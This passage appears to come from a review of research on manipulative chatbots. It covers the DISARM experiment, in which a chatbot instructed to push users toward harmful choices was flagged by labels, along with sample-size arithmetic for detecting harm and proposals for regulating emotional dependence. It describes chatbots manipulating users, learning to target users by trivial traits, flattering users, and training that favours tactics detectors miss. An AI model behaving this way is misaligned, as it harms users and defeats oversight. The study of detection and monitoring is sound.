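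In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed it to steer them towards something harmful. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants saw DISARM's labels after the third reply. Participants rated their belief in a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, beliefs moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing without the labels, and 3.3 points with them.

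The labels made people much less trusting of the chatbot's intentions, but had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. When the labels were shown, about 40% of participants' messages showed no resistance, and less than 5% questioned the chatbot's motives. Participants more often disputed what it had said or asked for something more specific. Those who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less, although people who were harder to persuade may simply have argued more.

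The labels were unusually accurate because the chatbot supplied them. Before each reply, it had to write down its hidden aim and the tactic it would use, and DISARM displayed that plan. Ordinary products would not display such a plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Manipulation would be even harder to detect in a chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to flatter them, since it might have no plan to display.

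The experiment also does not show that the labels helped people tell good advice from bad. Everyone talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a warning that made people distrust all advice would have produced much the same result. A fairer test would include an honest chatbot and check whether its users still believed it. The study covered only one session, and people may come to ignore labels they see every day.

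If a developer trained a chatbot on ratings from people who could see the labels, replies that avoided a label would probably earn better ratings, and training would favour tactics that the detector missed. Smith and colleagues also worry that the interface might reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. They suggest that it should sometimes help people leave the conversation, either for a new one or for a source other than AI. Warnings alone may not be enough, because in Chandra and colleagues' model even a perfectly rational user who knew about sycophancy was sometimes misled.

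### Measuring what happens to people

DISARM's before-and-after ratings are a better model for testing than a satisfaction survey, because they can detect influence that people enjoyed. Good advice also changes beliefs, so to tell whether a change was harmful, researchers need to compare people's final beliefs with the facts where they can, and their decisions with what they had wanted beforehand. They also need a randomly chosen comparison group, because people change their minds for many other reasons.

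Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users 15 points towards a false belief and has no effect on the others. The average shift is only 0.3 points. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, as they did among DISARM's participants who saw no labels, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about

$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{0.3^2} \approx 109{,}000.$$

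This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers could recruit the susceptible users separately, the effect to detect would be 15 points and they would need only 44 people in each group.

It is difficult to know whom to recruit. Researchers can look for lonely people, heavy users and those who already depend on a chatbot, but Williams and colleagues' model learned to target users by a trait as trivial as a preference for red. Groups defined in advance may miss the traits a model has learned to use. Developers could look for such traits by giving a model the same request with different notes about the user and comparing its replies.

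Some effects of a conversation appear or fade only after it ends. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, most of the change in people's opinions had worn off by the time the researchers contacted them again, so a test that stopped when the conversation did would have overstated the lasting effect. The same kind of test would have missed the booking assistant's harm entirely, because the couple had not yet gone to the restaurant. Following people for months is expensive and intrusive, and those who drop out may be the ones who fared worst, but it is the only way to find out whether a companion chatbot leaves lonely people with more or less human company.

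### Rules about emotional dependence

Few cases of emotional dependence would fall under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, which applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. Xu and colleagues describe two broader ways of regulating chatbots that act like friends or carers, and argue that neither works on its own.

One approach is to apply the same restriction to every user, for instance by making chatbots refuse sensitive topics or drop expressions of empathy. Xu and colleagues object that the harm usually comes from how a relationship develops, not from particular words. A chatbot that coolly lists options could foster the same dependence as one that says "I understand, and I am here" if both are available without limit. Coldness can also hurt someone whose distress comes from not being believed.

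The other approach is to give extra protection to listed groups, such as children, older people and those with a psychiatric diagnosis. No such list is complete, and people's circumstances change faster than their category. Someone who was coping well in January may be vulnerable by March, after getting divorced or losing a job. The categories also overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a bereaved 78-year-old who lives alone and has heart failure, and ask which group's rules should apply.

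One proposal is to regulate *vulnerability situations*, which combine the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and product features such as permanent memory or incentives to keep people engaged. Protection would rise when, for example, a user began to treat a chatbot as the only one who understood her, and fall again when that changed. Age would still matter, because a chatbot may shape what a child expects from relationships without leaving any sign in the conversation, so a regulator can't wait for evidence to appear there.

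This proposal depends on recognising when users are vulnerable, which nobody has yet shown a system can do reliably. The experiments on user feedback also point to a risk, because a model trained on users' approval could use that same information to exploit them. A separate monitor would be safer. It could call in a human or end a session without passing its assessment to the model that writes the replies. The developer would also have to keep the monitor's assessments out of that model's training data.
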